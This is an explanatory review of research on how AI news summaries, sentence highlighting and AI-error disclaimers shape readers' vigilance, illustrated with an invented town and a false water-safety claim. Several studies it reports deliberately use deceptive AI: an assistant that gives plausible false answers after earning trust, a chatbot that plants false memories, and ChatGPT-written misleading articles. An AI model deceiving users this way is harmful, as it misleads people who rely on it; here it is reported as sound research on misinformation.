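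Summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who knew little about the topic. This fits the account by Sperber and colleagues, since such people have few beliefs to check a claim against.

The findings suggest that readers were not fully vigilant towards the tool, because anyone who compared the summary with the list of results could have seen that it ignored one side. People spent about as long on the page whether or not it had a summary, which Xu, Dash and colleagues take as a sign of similar attention. But the pages with a summary had 100 more words, so people may have read the individual results a little less closely.

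The experiment can't show that AI caused the effect, because nobody read a one-sided paragraph by a human writer. It also measured opinions, not whether people came to believe anything false. Someone might think better of raw milk after reading about its benefits and still know that it can carry dangerous bacteria. Participants couldn't click on the results, and the web addresses were invented, so a doubtful reader couldn't investigate further. Finally, the researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, whereas the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues audited usually reduced political slant. The experiment therefore shows how a slanted summary can affect opinions, but not how often real summaries have that effect.

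Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of online reviews than after reading human-written text, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. This suggests that AI summaries can be unusually persuasive, but it doesn't show that the buyers were less careful, since the AI text may have been clearer or more favourable to the product.

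### What people read first

Readers usually see a summary before the material it summarises. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used product reviews to study how much this order matters. They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading Amazon's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other.

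The researchers took real Amazon summaries and reversed their judgements by hand to produce positive and negative versions. For example, one summary described the camera's autofocus as fast in one version and slow in the other. Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews across four products, so the summary and reviews agreed for two products and conflicted for the other two.

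The table shows how much closer the AI summary moved people's attitudes to its verdict, on a five-point scale. The figures are calculated from the study's statistical model, for a person whose earlier rating was average.

| AI summary | Shift when seen before the reviews | Shift when seen after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

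Negative summaries may have had more effect partly because people had just read the seller's description. If the description left them with a good impression of the product, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

Customer reviews affected people about equally whether they came before or after the summary. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. A misleading first impression can therefore fade if people then read the original material, but few people who see an AI answer to a news question go on to read it.

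The order effect could be reasonable. Someone who has already read the reviews learns little from a summary of them, and has good reason to ignore one that contradicts them. Participants also became more cautious when they noticed a conflict. When the two sources agreed, 89% said they had enough information, compared with 81% when they disagreed. This is evidence that people can be vigilant towards a summary if they see the material it summarizes.

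After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the AI summary although the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite error in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues call the first error "unrecognized reliance". It is a problem for vigilance because people can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice.

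But the 28% probably overstates the problem. Suppose someone reads a summary that calls the camera unreliable, lowers their rating, and then reads four reviews that describe the same faults in detail. The reviews may not change the rating again, but they could still be the better evidence. The reader could then reasonably call them more helpful, even though the study would record the summary as more influential.

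Applying these findings to news requires caution. The reversed summaries were blunter than most of Amazon's, no real money was at stake, and a camera's quality is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers compared AI summaries with customer reviews but not with a summary written by a person, which might have shaped first impressions just as strongly.

### Making a dispute look balanced

A summary can also mislead people about what others think. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated discussion threads on political topics. Some threads came with an AI summary of the arguments, and others with the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The written summaries made polarised discussions look more balanced than they were, and people who saw them changed their opinions less. The percentages made people more likely to adopt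 the majority's view than reading the comments alone did.

A summary can hide how many people hold each view by giving both sides equal space. The sentence "Some residents fear the switch to chloramine, while others welcome it" accurately describes a thread that splits evenly, but also one in which nine out of ten residents are afraid. A news summary could likewise give one dissenting expert as much space as the majority who agree.

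Whether this makes readers more or less vigilant depends on whether the majority is right. A summary that hides the numbers may protect the reader from following the crowd if the nine frightened residents have all heard the false story about Dunholt, but it removes useful evidence if nine toxicologists agree that the water is safe. Govers and colleagues measured opinions, so their results don't show which readers ended up closer to the truth. They do show that the summary's format matters, since two true descriptions of the same thread influenced people differently.

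Reading a summary may also change what people contribute to a discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without consistently making them more hostile, but people engaged less with the threads and their comments became more like the summary. If everyone in Eastmere discusses the same three bullet points, they may write better comments but be less likely to mention a fact the summary left out, even one that would expose a falsehood.

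### When the tool contradicts the source

Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, which would give some people a news article and others only its AI summary, and compare how well the two groups spot errors. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports a close substitute, an experiment with videos.

The researchers asked 917 people in the United States and the United Kingdom factual questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the 2023 loss of the Titan submersible and the history of the Olympic Games. Each person answered nine questions over three rounds and could watch the YouTube videos that contained the answers. Some people also had an AI assistant that could process the videos. For one group, the assistant was meant to be accurate throughout. For another, it was meant to be accurate for the first two rounds, but gave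 plausible, false answers in the third without warning.

The table shows the approximate share of correct answers for videos of one to five minutes. A person counts as having watched the relevant part if they saw more than half of it.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate AI | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive AI | 81% | 20% |

With the deceptive assistant, people answered about 60% of the questions on these videos without watching the relevant part. Most of those answers were wrong, even though the correct information was in a video on the same screen. This over-reliance is better evidence of lost vigilance than the changes of opinion in the search experiment. It also resembles automation complacency, because the assistant had been reliable until the last round.

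People rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 on average, with or without AI, and only modestly lower when they hadn't watched the relevant part. People without AI were confident even when they skipped that part, though about half of their answers were then wrong, so AI didn't create the overconfidence, but it didn't reduce it either.

Among people who skipped the relevant part of a longer video, the accurate assistant raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points, and the deceptive one lowered it by about 30. If the same figures applied to an assistant that gave both right and wrong answers, it would help these people overall as long as it was right more than about 46% of the time. Current assistants are usually right much more often than that. But this calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and believing a plausible falsehood may be worse than making a poor guess.

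Participants chose whether to watch the videos, so some of the gap between those who watched and those who didn't may exist because careful people both watch more and question the assistant more. The experiment tested only vigilance towards the assistant. The researchers treated the videos as correct, so participants didn't have to judge whether to believe a source. There was also no human assistant for comparison, so we don't know whether people would have been equally trusting of a friend who claimed to have watched the video.

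Møller and colleagues describe similar results with text. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people who searched with a language model finished faster than people who used ordinary search and were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

### False memories

In the video experiment, many people had never seen the correct answer. A false summary could also change the memory of someone who had seen the correct answer. Suppose a reader finishes the Courier's article, remembers that a campaigner made the claim about Dunholt, and sees the browser's bullet the next morning. A week later, the reader may remember the hospital admissions as something the newspaper had established.

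Loftus, Sutton and colleagues explain in *The history of an idea* that people who receive misleading information after an event often report it later as their own memory. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Researchers studied it intensively before AI summaries existed, so finding it with an AI summary doesn't by itself show that AI poses a special danger.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested people's memory of articles, which makes the experiment more like news reading than most work on false memory. All 180 participants read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. Everyone later answered questions about what they remembered.

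According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest accurate ones. Those who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than people in the honest and no-intervention groups, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This result is mildly reassuring about summaries that people read after the original. But it is uncertain, because an even split would have put only 36 people in each group, and an experiment that small can easily miss a modest effect. Conversation may be riskier because a chatbot can repeat a false detail and respond to what the person says. Unlike these participants, most users of AI news summaries haven't read the article first, so they have no accurate memory to conflict with a false summary.

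Research on police reports gives more reason for concern. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it. In a related conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers say errors in such reports can distort how people remember and perceive an incident. Actively reviewing the report partly protected people.

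People may defer more readily to a police report than to a bullet point in a browser, because the report has more authority. The one-day delay is realistic for news, though, since people often see a story again the next morning. Comparing the AI report with an identical one attributed to an officer would show whether people are less guarded against errors from a machine.

### Shallower knowledge

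Even an accurate summary could affect vigilance later if people who rely on it learn less about the subject. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested a version of this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). They argue that people who read a summary end up with shallower knowledge, even when the core facts are the same, because they don't have to find and combine sources themselves.

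*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice. In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and received the same prepared information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, both groups used Google to prepare advice on a healthier lifestyle, but one read ordinary results and the other read an AI Overview.

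People who used summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like everyone else's. In a further experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). The differences persisted even when the summaries included live web links.

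The second experiment is the most convincing because both groups received the same information. It suggests that the format, and not only ChatGPT's selection of facts, affects how much people engage with a subject. An earlier study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), similarly found that using a language model instead of a search engine reduced students' mental effort but also the depth of their scientific inquiry.

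However, Melumad and Yun mainly measured how people learned and what advice they wrote. They did not ask participants to spot false claims, so the shallower learning they found doesn't show that readers became less vigilant. The participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, as Hedrih notes, so they had little reason to do more than the summary required. People might also have written thinner advice after reading a good gardening leaflet, because a human-written summary spares them the same work. Planting a garden also takes practical knowledge that readers don't need in order to understand a council vote.

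The results could still matter for vigilance because people use what they know to judge new claims. Three sentences on whether chloramine is safe may leave out that many towns have used it for decades. A reader who opens several pages about chloramine may learn this, and so find the story from Dunholt odd. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would mean giving both groups a new false claim after they had finished learning.

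### What readers remember from a good summary

Several studies have found that summaries help people learn. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered more from summaries than from full texts and were better at applying what they had learned to related subjects.

*Generating the Past* (2025) compares AI summaries with human writing, which most of the other experiments do not. In two experiments, people who read AI summaries of historical events recalled more facts than people who read human-written ones. In the first, which had 193 participants, those who read an AI summary of the Seattle General Strike correctly answered more questions about it, on average, than those who read a blog post. This is evidence that AI can explain some subjects more memorably than human writers do, but a history lesson usually has no false claim for the reader to detect.

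The advantage over search is less clear for political information, which is closer to news. Møller and colleagues describe experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge compared with no help, but about as much as Google did. There was some evidence that using ChatGPT directly improved comprehension.

Research on education is also broadly favourable. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the intellectual habits people need when using language models, reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, each combining many earlier studies. Students who used language models tended to show moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, and moderate gains in higher-order reasoning. One of the four found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. Much of this work concerned tutoring and other classroom uses, in which students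 do more than read a summary.

These benefits don't necessarily contradict Melumad and Yun. Recall tests usually cover the main facts, which a good summary makes easy to find. People writing advice also draw on examples and details that a summary may leave out. A reader could therefore remember the council's decision better after reading three bullet points and still know less about chloramine than someone who spent half an hour searching.

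Without a summary, a busy reader would often read only the headline or nothing, so an accurate summary is likely to leave that person better informed. But people can also remember a summary's mistakes. If the browser's three bullets are easier to remember than the Courier's article, the reader may recall the council vote correctly and be just as sure of the summary's false claim that forty people in Dunholt went to hospital.

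## What does highlighting do to readers' attention and suspicion?

Highlighting can change which parts of an article people read and how much they believe them, but it can't add a false sentence, because it leaves the reporter's words unchanged. Some highlights mark passages that probably matter to the reader, and others mark passages the reader should treat with caution.

### How software picks out relevant sentences

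Relevance highlighting starts from something that stands for the reader's interests, such as a question they typed or a profile of the stories they usually open. A common method is to split the article into sentences and have a language model turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model does the same with the question or profile. The software then scores how well each sentence matches the reader's interests:

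*similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

Here *a* and *b* are the two vectors. To get *a · b*, the software multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adds the results. The length of a vector, |*a*|, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. In the example below, the score runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a perfect match). The software marks every sentence that scores above a threshold. A news feed can rank whole stories the same way.

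Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses only three, which measure how much a sentence concerns water treatment, illness and official business. Suppose the rival paper in Eastmere did reach the Dunholt hospital. A reader asks "Can chloramine in tap water make people ill?" and opens that paper's story. The question's vector is (1, 1, 0) and the threshold is 0.6.

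| Sentence in the story | Vector | Similarity | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted seven to four to put chloramine in the water. | (2, 0, 2) | 0.50 | No |
| Chloramine in the water put forty people in hospital in Dunholt, a campaigner said. | (2, 2, 1) | 0.94 | Yes |
| A hospital spokesman said there was no record of this. | (0, 1, 2) | 0.32 | No |
| The water company will flush the pipes in February. | (2, 0, 1) | 0.63 | Yes |

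The campaigner's sentence scores highest, at (1 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 1) / (√2 × 3), or 0.94, because it is about exactly what the reader asked. The hospital's denial scores lowest, below even the sentence about flushing pipes, because it uses "this" instead of repeating the claim. A threshold low enough to mark the denial, about 0.3, would mark the whole story.

The formula's score for a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. "Chloramine in the water put nobody in hospital" would probably score about as high as the false claim, so a small choice of wording by the reporter can determine whether readers notice the correction. Developers can reduce the problem by scoring each sentence together with its neighbours, but that won't help if the correction comes ten paragraphs later.

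People who tried automatic highlights for skimming scientific papers had a similar problem. *Scim* (2022) reports that they found the highlights useful in dense passages but often lacked the context needed to understand them. That context could be in the next line or in another section, so they had to go back and forth. These readers could at least tell that something was missing. A news reader has less reason to look for a denial, because the campaigner's sentence makes sense without it.

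Software can also learn what to mark from other people's highlights. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) examines web pages on which many people marked passages for their own use. The marks clustered near the beginning, and the marked sentences tended to be long. A program that kept only the start of each page therefore seemed to match readers' choices, but the match disappeared once the analysis accounted for position. In the paper, such marks are a record of what people chose to keep, not of what is objectively important. A tool that copied them without adjustment might well miss a short denial in the ninth paragraph.

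### What relevance marks do to reading

Researchers have mostly studied marks like these as an aid to learning. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) had thirty people read non-fiction texts of about 500 words. For one text, an AI picked three passages and put a summary of each in the margin. For another, the readers picked the three passages and the AI summarised them. Two hours later, the readers had a minute to answer six multiple-choice questions on each text from memory.

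Comprehension did not measurably differ between people who chose passages for their notes and those who had the AI choose, though with so few participants and questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People finished about 39 seconds sooner when the AI chose, but they felt far less ownership of the notes, with a median rating of about 7 out of 100, compared with 50 when they chose for themselves. Most preferred to choose. One said that generating all the notes at once would encourage people not to read the document. The AI tended to pick passages near the beginning, while people spread theirs through the text.

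An earlier experiment by the same two researchers also suggests that choosing what to highlight matters. According to the University of Waterloo's *Less highlighting equals more learning* (2024), 127 people read a short story and took a 20-question test 24 hours later. One group could not highlight, another could highlight up to 150 words, and a third could highlight as much as they liked. Comprehension was 11% higher with the limit than with unlimited highlighting, Israel Hayom (2024) reports. A limit forces readers to decide what matters most, a decision that automatic highlighting takes away from them. But the researchers varied only how much people could highlight for themselves, so the result is at best indirect evidence against automatic highlighting.

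In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, an experiment with ready-made highlights, irrelevant highlights significantly lowered comprehension among "field-independent" readers, who are good at separating a detail from its surroundings, but had no such effect on other readers. This is surprising, because field-independent people ought to find a bad highlight easier to ignore.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Personalization Paradox* that highlighting can become superficial when people do it for an AI's benefit. Readers did the highlighting themselves, so the experiment didn't test automatic highlighting. Forty-six people read two New York Times articles that took opposite sides on a subject such as vaping, then wrote an essay with an AI's suggestions. The AI based its suggestions only on the person's highlights in one group and on the full articles in the other.

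The first group highlighted more and read for longer, but they highlighted to give the AI material rather than to understand the articles. They later edited their essays less and relied on the AI more. In a news app that recorded only reading time and highlights, they would have looked like the more careful readers.

Lawyers have unusually strong reasons to worry about missing something in a quick reading. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, interviewed 22 legal professionals and showed them a tool that greys out the less important words in a text, leaving dark words that still form grammatical sentences. Several participants expected it to speed up their reading, and one said it would spare them the first reading altogether. Earlier in the interview, the same person had warned that skimming can miss hidden clauses. Another participant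 called skimming "an invitation to [make] mistakes".

These were opinions about skimming in general and about a demonstration, so they don't show that the tool causes mistakes. The tool also has an advantage over a summary, because a greyed-out clause is still on the page for anyone who looks. So is the hospital's denial in the rival paper.

None of these studies tested whether people noticed misinformation. A reader who sees only the campaigner's sentence highlighted in yellow could plausibly miss the denial below it, but nobody appears to have tested this with news.

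### Marks that warn

Other software highlights wording that seems doubtful, subjective or manipulative. In the rival paper's story, it might also mark the campaigner's sentence, with a note that the claim rests on one person. A reader who is used to relevance marks could easily mistake the same yellow highlighting for a recommendation.

Shokri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Highlighting Subjective Language on Perceived News Trustworthiness*, tested the effect of highlighting sentences that express opinions or feelings. They showed 136 Americans ten articles each about COVID-19 vaccination, drawn from a pool of 17. Each person rated every article twice on a four-point trust scale, once with the subjective sentences highlighted in yellow and once without, which produced 1,334 pairs of ratings.

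Average trust fell from 2.68 without the marks to 2.47 with them. About two-thirds of the ratings did not change, a fifth went down and the rest went up. Trust fell for 14 of the 17 articles, and it tended to fall further when more of the article was subjective. The order in which people saw the two versions made no difference.

We can't tell from this experiment whether highlighting lowers trust only for unreliable articles, which matters a great deal for vigilance, because all 17 articles were true and came from reliable outlets. Shokri and colleagues suggest that such highlighting may help readers assess potentially misleading articles, but to show that, they would have needed to include some misleading articles and find that trust fell more for those. Readers may have become more suspicious in general or more discerning, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

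The fall in trust may still be justified. The researchers defined trust as how fair and unbiased the author seemed, and an article full of opinion may deserve a lower score. A reader can think a reporter is biased and still believe the facts. The experiment also tested highlighting under better conditions than real use, since three of the researchers chose the subjective sentences by hand and software would make more errors.

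In *Iffy-Or-Not*, Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) built a browser extension that highlights fallacies (flaws in reasoning, such as an appeal to emotion) and offers search queries and questions to help readers look into them. In a technical test, its language model classified fallacies with 84% accuracy on average. Eighteen people then used the extension on an online forum. Many said it made them pay more attention to questionable sentences, and some learned to spot the fallacies without it. Participants also noticed unsupported statements that the extension had failed to mark.

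The extension's designers chose not to judge whether claims were true, and they warned users that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Three participants still admitted to dismissing claims as false because they contained a fallacy. If an Eastmere councillor argued that chloramine must be safe because everyone on the council drinks it, highlighting the argument would be justified, but a reader who concluded that the water was dangerous would be making a worse mistake than the councillor.

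The most encouraging results come from a tool that does much more than mark sentences. In *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence*, Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues (2026) had 100 people, most of them aged 18 to 34, read news in a laboratory with or without a browser dashboard that gave information about bias, source quality and credibility. People who had the dashboard were better at identifying false information, ran more web searches, cross-checked more sources and felt more confident in their judgements.

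However, the dashboard combined several features, so the experiment can't show which of them helped, or whether marks in the text would help by themselves. The dashboard also only simulated a live analysis of the articles, so the experiment didn't test how people would cope with a working product's errors. The researchers defined discernment broadly, including people's ratings of their own ability, and they describe their findings as indicative patterns, not definitive proof of cause. More searching isn't always a good sign either, as the experiment by Aslett and colleagues showed.

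### When a warning is wrong or missing

The best evidence on how people treat unmarked items comes from research on image labels. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, who judged whether the claims in social media posts were true. AI-generated and human-made images each appeared with both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

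A label on an AI image shows where the picture came from, not whether the claim is true, but people used it as a sign of falsehood. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (about 84.9% of the time) than when it had none (82.1%). Those who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made images, which mostly had no label.

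Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a standard measure of discernment, where 0 is no better than guessing, the average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The researchers had hoped that labels might make people think harder about every post, but they found no sign of that.

People in the third group also relied on the labels, although some were wrong. They caught fewer of the false claims with AI images than people who saw only correct labels, presumably because some of those images had no label. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an AI rated the credibility of posts, and users tended to adopt its rating even when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

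Explaining a warning may make people rely on it less. *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which 2,692 people each judged 24 COVID-19 news items, half of them fake. The fake items carried a warning that an AI system disputed them. Some people also saw a bar chart of the system's scores for the source, the content and other users' comments. How well people detected fake news depended on how reliable the system was. People trusted the warnings less when they saw the charts, which seemed to make them suspect that the AI had missed other fakes.

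That suspicion could be useful, because a reader who expects the AI to miss things has a reason to check unmarked items. But every group saw warnings, so the experiments can't show how much the warnings helped or whether they made unmarked items more believable.

### Is unmarked text safer?

Researchers call this last possibility the implied truth effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and colleagues in which people who saw warnings on some items trusted the unlabelled ones more, because they assumed those had passed a fact-check. The same thing could happen within a single article. One of Lim and colleagues' participants feared that people would look only at the highlighted part, take everything else as accurate and stop thinking for themselves. There is little evidence about sentences within an article beyond worries like this one.

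Readers can reasonably trust unmarked text somewhat more, but they would be wrong to assume that none of it is misleading. Suppose 10 of the 100 sentences in an article are misleading, and software marks six of these and nothing else. Four of the remaining 94 sentences are misleading, so the chance that an unmarked sentence is misleading falls from 10% to about 4%.

Even that error might leave a reader better off. The table assumes that a reader working alone catches half of the misleading sentences the software leaves unmarked.

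| | Misleading sentences caught, of 10 |
|---|---|
| No marks | 5 |
| Software marks 6, reader trusts the rest | 6 |
| Software marks 6, reader stays careful | 8 |
| Software marks 4, reader trusts the rest | 4 |
| Software marks 4, reader stays careful | 7 |

The marks help people who trust everything unmarked only if the software finds more than they would have found alone. Even a weak tool helps people who stay careful, though the gain shrinks if the software mostly finds what they would have caught anyway. The table also leaves out false alarms, which would lead some readers to reject sound sentences.

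Relevance marks may lead readers to skip the unmarked text, rather than trust it too much. Readers of the rival paper's story would then believe the campaigner because they hadn't read the hospital's denial.

### Rhetoric highlighting

The most ambitious plan for warning marks is "rhetoric highlighting", one of five technologies that *Design Sketches* (2025) says might help people work out what to trust. The plan comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. An AI layer would run wherever people read and gently flag sentences that persuade by misleading, such as those that use emotionally loaded language, insinuation, selective quotation, buried assumptions, misused statistics or citations that don't support the claim.

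The software would first break a text into its explicit and implied claims, then fetch the relevant passages from any works it cites. Next, classifiers would look for each type of problem and estimate how serious it was. Finally, the software would select which problems to show, to avoid overwhelming the reader with repetitive flags. Minor issues would get a faint underline, and different types of manipulation would get different colours. Readers could hover over a mark for a one-line explanation, click for the evidence, or hide a whole category.

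This design deals with some of the problems in the experiments. Highlighting a sentence in yellow without explanation leaves readers to guess what is wrong with it, whereas they can check a note such as "the cited report doesn't give this figure." Retrieving the cited works would also let the software catch errors unrelated to tone.

Forethought's main worry about feasibility is cost. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, reads 600 sentences. If the software queries a language model five times per sentence and each query uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an hour of reading takes 3 million tokens. At December 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. But the software needs to highlight a news article only once for all its readers. A 40-sentence article would use 200,000 tokens and cost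 about seven cents at the lowest price, which is trivial for a story with thousands of readers.

Getting people to use these tools may be harder. Forethought expects that most people won't care enough to seek them out, and suggests building them into browsers and platforms or starting with specialists such as journalists, peer reviewers and legislative staff. Some of Lim and colleagues' participants would resist even then. One saw no need for software to police opinions on a forum, and another wanted simple answers and found that the extension only raised more questions. But the participants who said they got less enjoyment from effortful thinking used the extension more. That is a hopeful sign, though it comes from 18 people whom the researchers had asked to try the tool.

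Forethought hopes mainly that highlighting will change what writers do. If people know that a misleading sentence will be highlighted for every reader, they have a reason not to write it. Enough pressure of this kind might move a society towards a "high-honesty equilibrium", in which most public statements are honest because dishonesty seldom benefits the speaker. Readers could then be less vigilant without believing more falsehoods, much as they could with a very good filter. A version of the tool for writers would flag problems before publication.

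This is a hope, not a finding, and Forethought acknowledges that AI could also make things much worse. It asks whether people would trust good versions of these tools but not distorted ones. Whoever controls the highlighting could flag one party's rhetoric more often than another's, and most readers couldn't tell.

Writers might also learn to avoid the marks without becoming more honest. If Eastmere Uncovered rewrote its story in the flat style of a news agency, software that checked only tone would have nothing to mark, though software that also checked evidence could still flag the unnamed engineer.

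## Do warnings about AI errors make readers more careful?

Most AI products display a line of small print under every answer warning that AI can make mistakes. This warning is much plainer than the coloured underlines that Forethought proposes, and it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Supporters of such warnings argue that they teach readers to be skeptical of other sources too. A reader who remembers Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione, or who sees a disclaimer every day, learns that fluent text can be false and may then question newspapers and websites more closely. Some critics expect readers to ignore the disclaimers, while others expect them to become so suspicious that they disbelieve true stories along with false ones.

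People may have learned to be more wary of AI-generated pictures. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, summarise a review of 24 randomised trials by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium. They report that people now find deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images and videos, less credible than they did a few years ago. They attribute this to public awareness, helped by crude fakes such as hands with seven fingers. The trend for false text is the opposite, and people often find AI's falsehoods more believable than the truth. A wrong figure in a summary looks just like a right one, so readers who never open the source may not see the mistakes that could teach them to be careful.

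### Most people already know

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three-quarters said they check its output at least some of the time, for example against other material online. The true share may be lower because these are self-reports, like those about clicking on chatbots' sources, and "some of the time" may mean very seldom.

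The respondents also marked the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample statements about AI. They tended to dislike general warnings about mistakes and to prefer guidance to check the results. This tells a company which wording its users like, but not which wording makes them check. (Three of the five researchers work at Google, which has to write such notices.)

Participants in the product-review experiment by Wang and colleagues were swayed by AI summaries even though they were already sceptical of them, so the researchers suspect that making such people more sceptical would achieve little.

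### A misleading article by ChatGPT

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, compared the small print with stronger measures in two experiments with 1,223 US adults. They had ChatGPT write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some participants read an article attributed to ChatGPT, others read the same text attributed to an invented human author, and a control group read something harmless. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

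The misleading articles made people agree more with the theory, and naming AI as the author at the top did not significantly change this effect.

The table shows how each measure affected people who read the article under ChatGPT's name, compared with those who read it without a warning.

| Measure | General trust in AI information | Agreement with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer after the article | No clear change | No clear change |
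| Passage beforehand on AI's flaws | Lower | No significant change |
| Correction after the article | No clear change | Lower |
| Both passage and correction | Lower | Lower, and not clearly above the control group |

The disclaimer was ChatGPT's own: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The passage was far more detailed. In the second experiment, it ran to 301 words and explained that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and research, and attribute them to experts who may not exist. The article that followed cited a made-up professor's findings from a made-up conference. People trusted AI less afterwards, but they still agreed with the theory more than the control group did.

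The correction was only 77 words long. It said that a fact-check had found some of the arguments misleading, and it gave the main criticisms of the theory. It changed people's opinions of the theory but not of AI.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the passage failed because people didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. This fits Sperber and colleagues' distinction between vigilance towards a source and vigilance towards its content. Someone who distrusts ChatGPT still has to work out which of its sentences are wrong, and the passage didn't help with that.

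But the contrast between the passage and the correction is weaker than the table suggests. In the second experiment, the passage lowered agreement by 0.25 standard deviations and the correction by 0.36, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. An experiment with about 100 people in each group would miss a true effect of 0.25 standard deviations more than half the time. The IPIE review also found that explanations and reminders given beforehand made misinformation less credible, by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

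*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* supports the same conclusion. Its 400 participants read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A passage explaining how AI can mislead reduced belief in the misleading article's claims, and adding an educational activity reduced it further, but neither removed the article's influence. Lessons about AI therefore probably affect belief a little, even though the shorter passage in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment had no visible effect.

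In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, nobody who read the passage went on to read an accurate article by AI, so we can't tell whether the passage would have made them reject accurate articles too. Research on labels gives some reason to think it would. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people thought an article was less accurate when a note under it attributed it to ChatGPT, though the note's other effects were limited. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate whether the headlines were true or false. They also cite an experiment in which a disclaimer made Democrats doubt only a story that suited their politics, and Republicans doubt only one that didn't suit theirs. Because its effect depended on readers' party, the disclaimer wasn't teaching them to check.

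### Two minutes about fake news

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) used both true and false news so they could measure discernment and suspicion separately. In November 2023 they ran a preregistered experiment with 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news story, with a realistic picture, about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a third watched no video. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

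The video about fake news did not make people better at telling true from false. On an index where 0 means guessing, people who watched it averaged 0.14, compared with 0.12 for people who saw no video.

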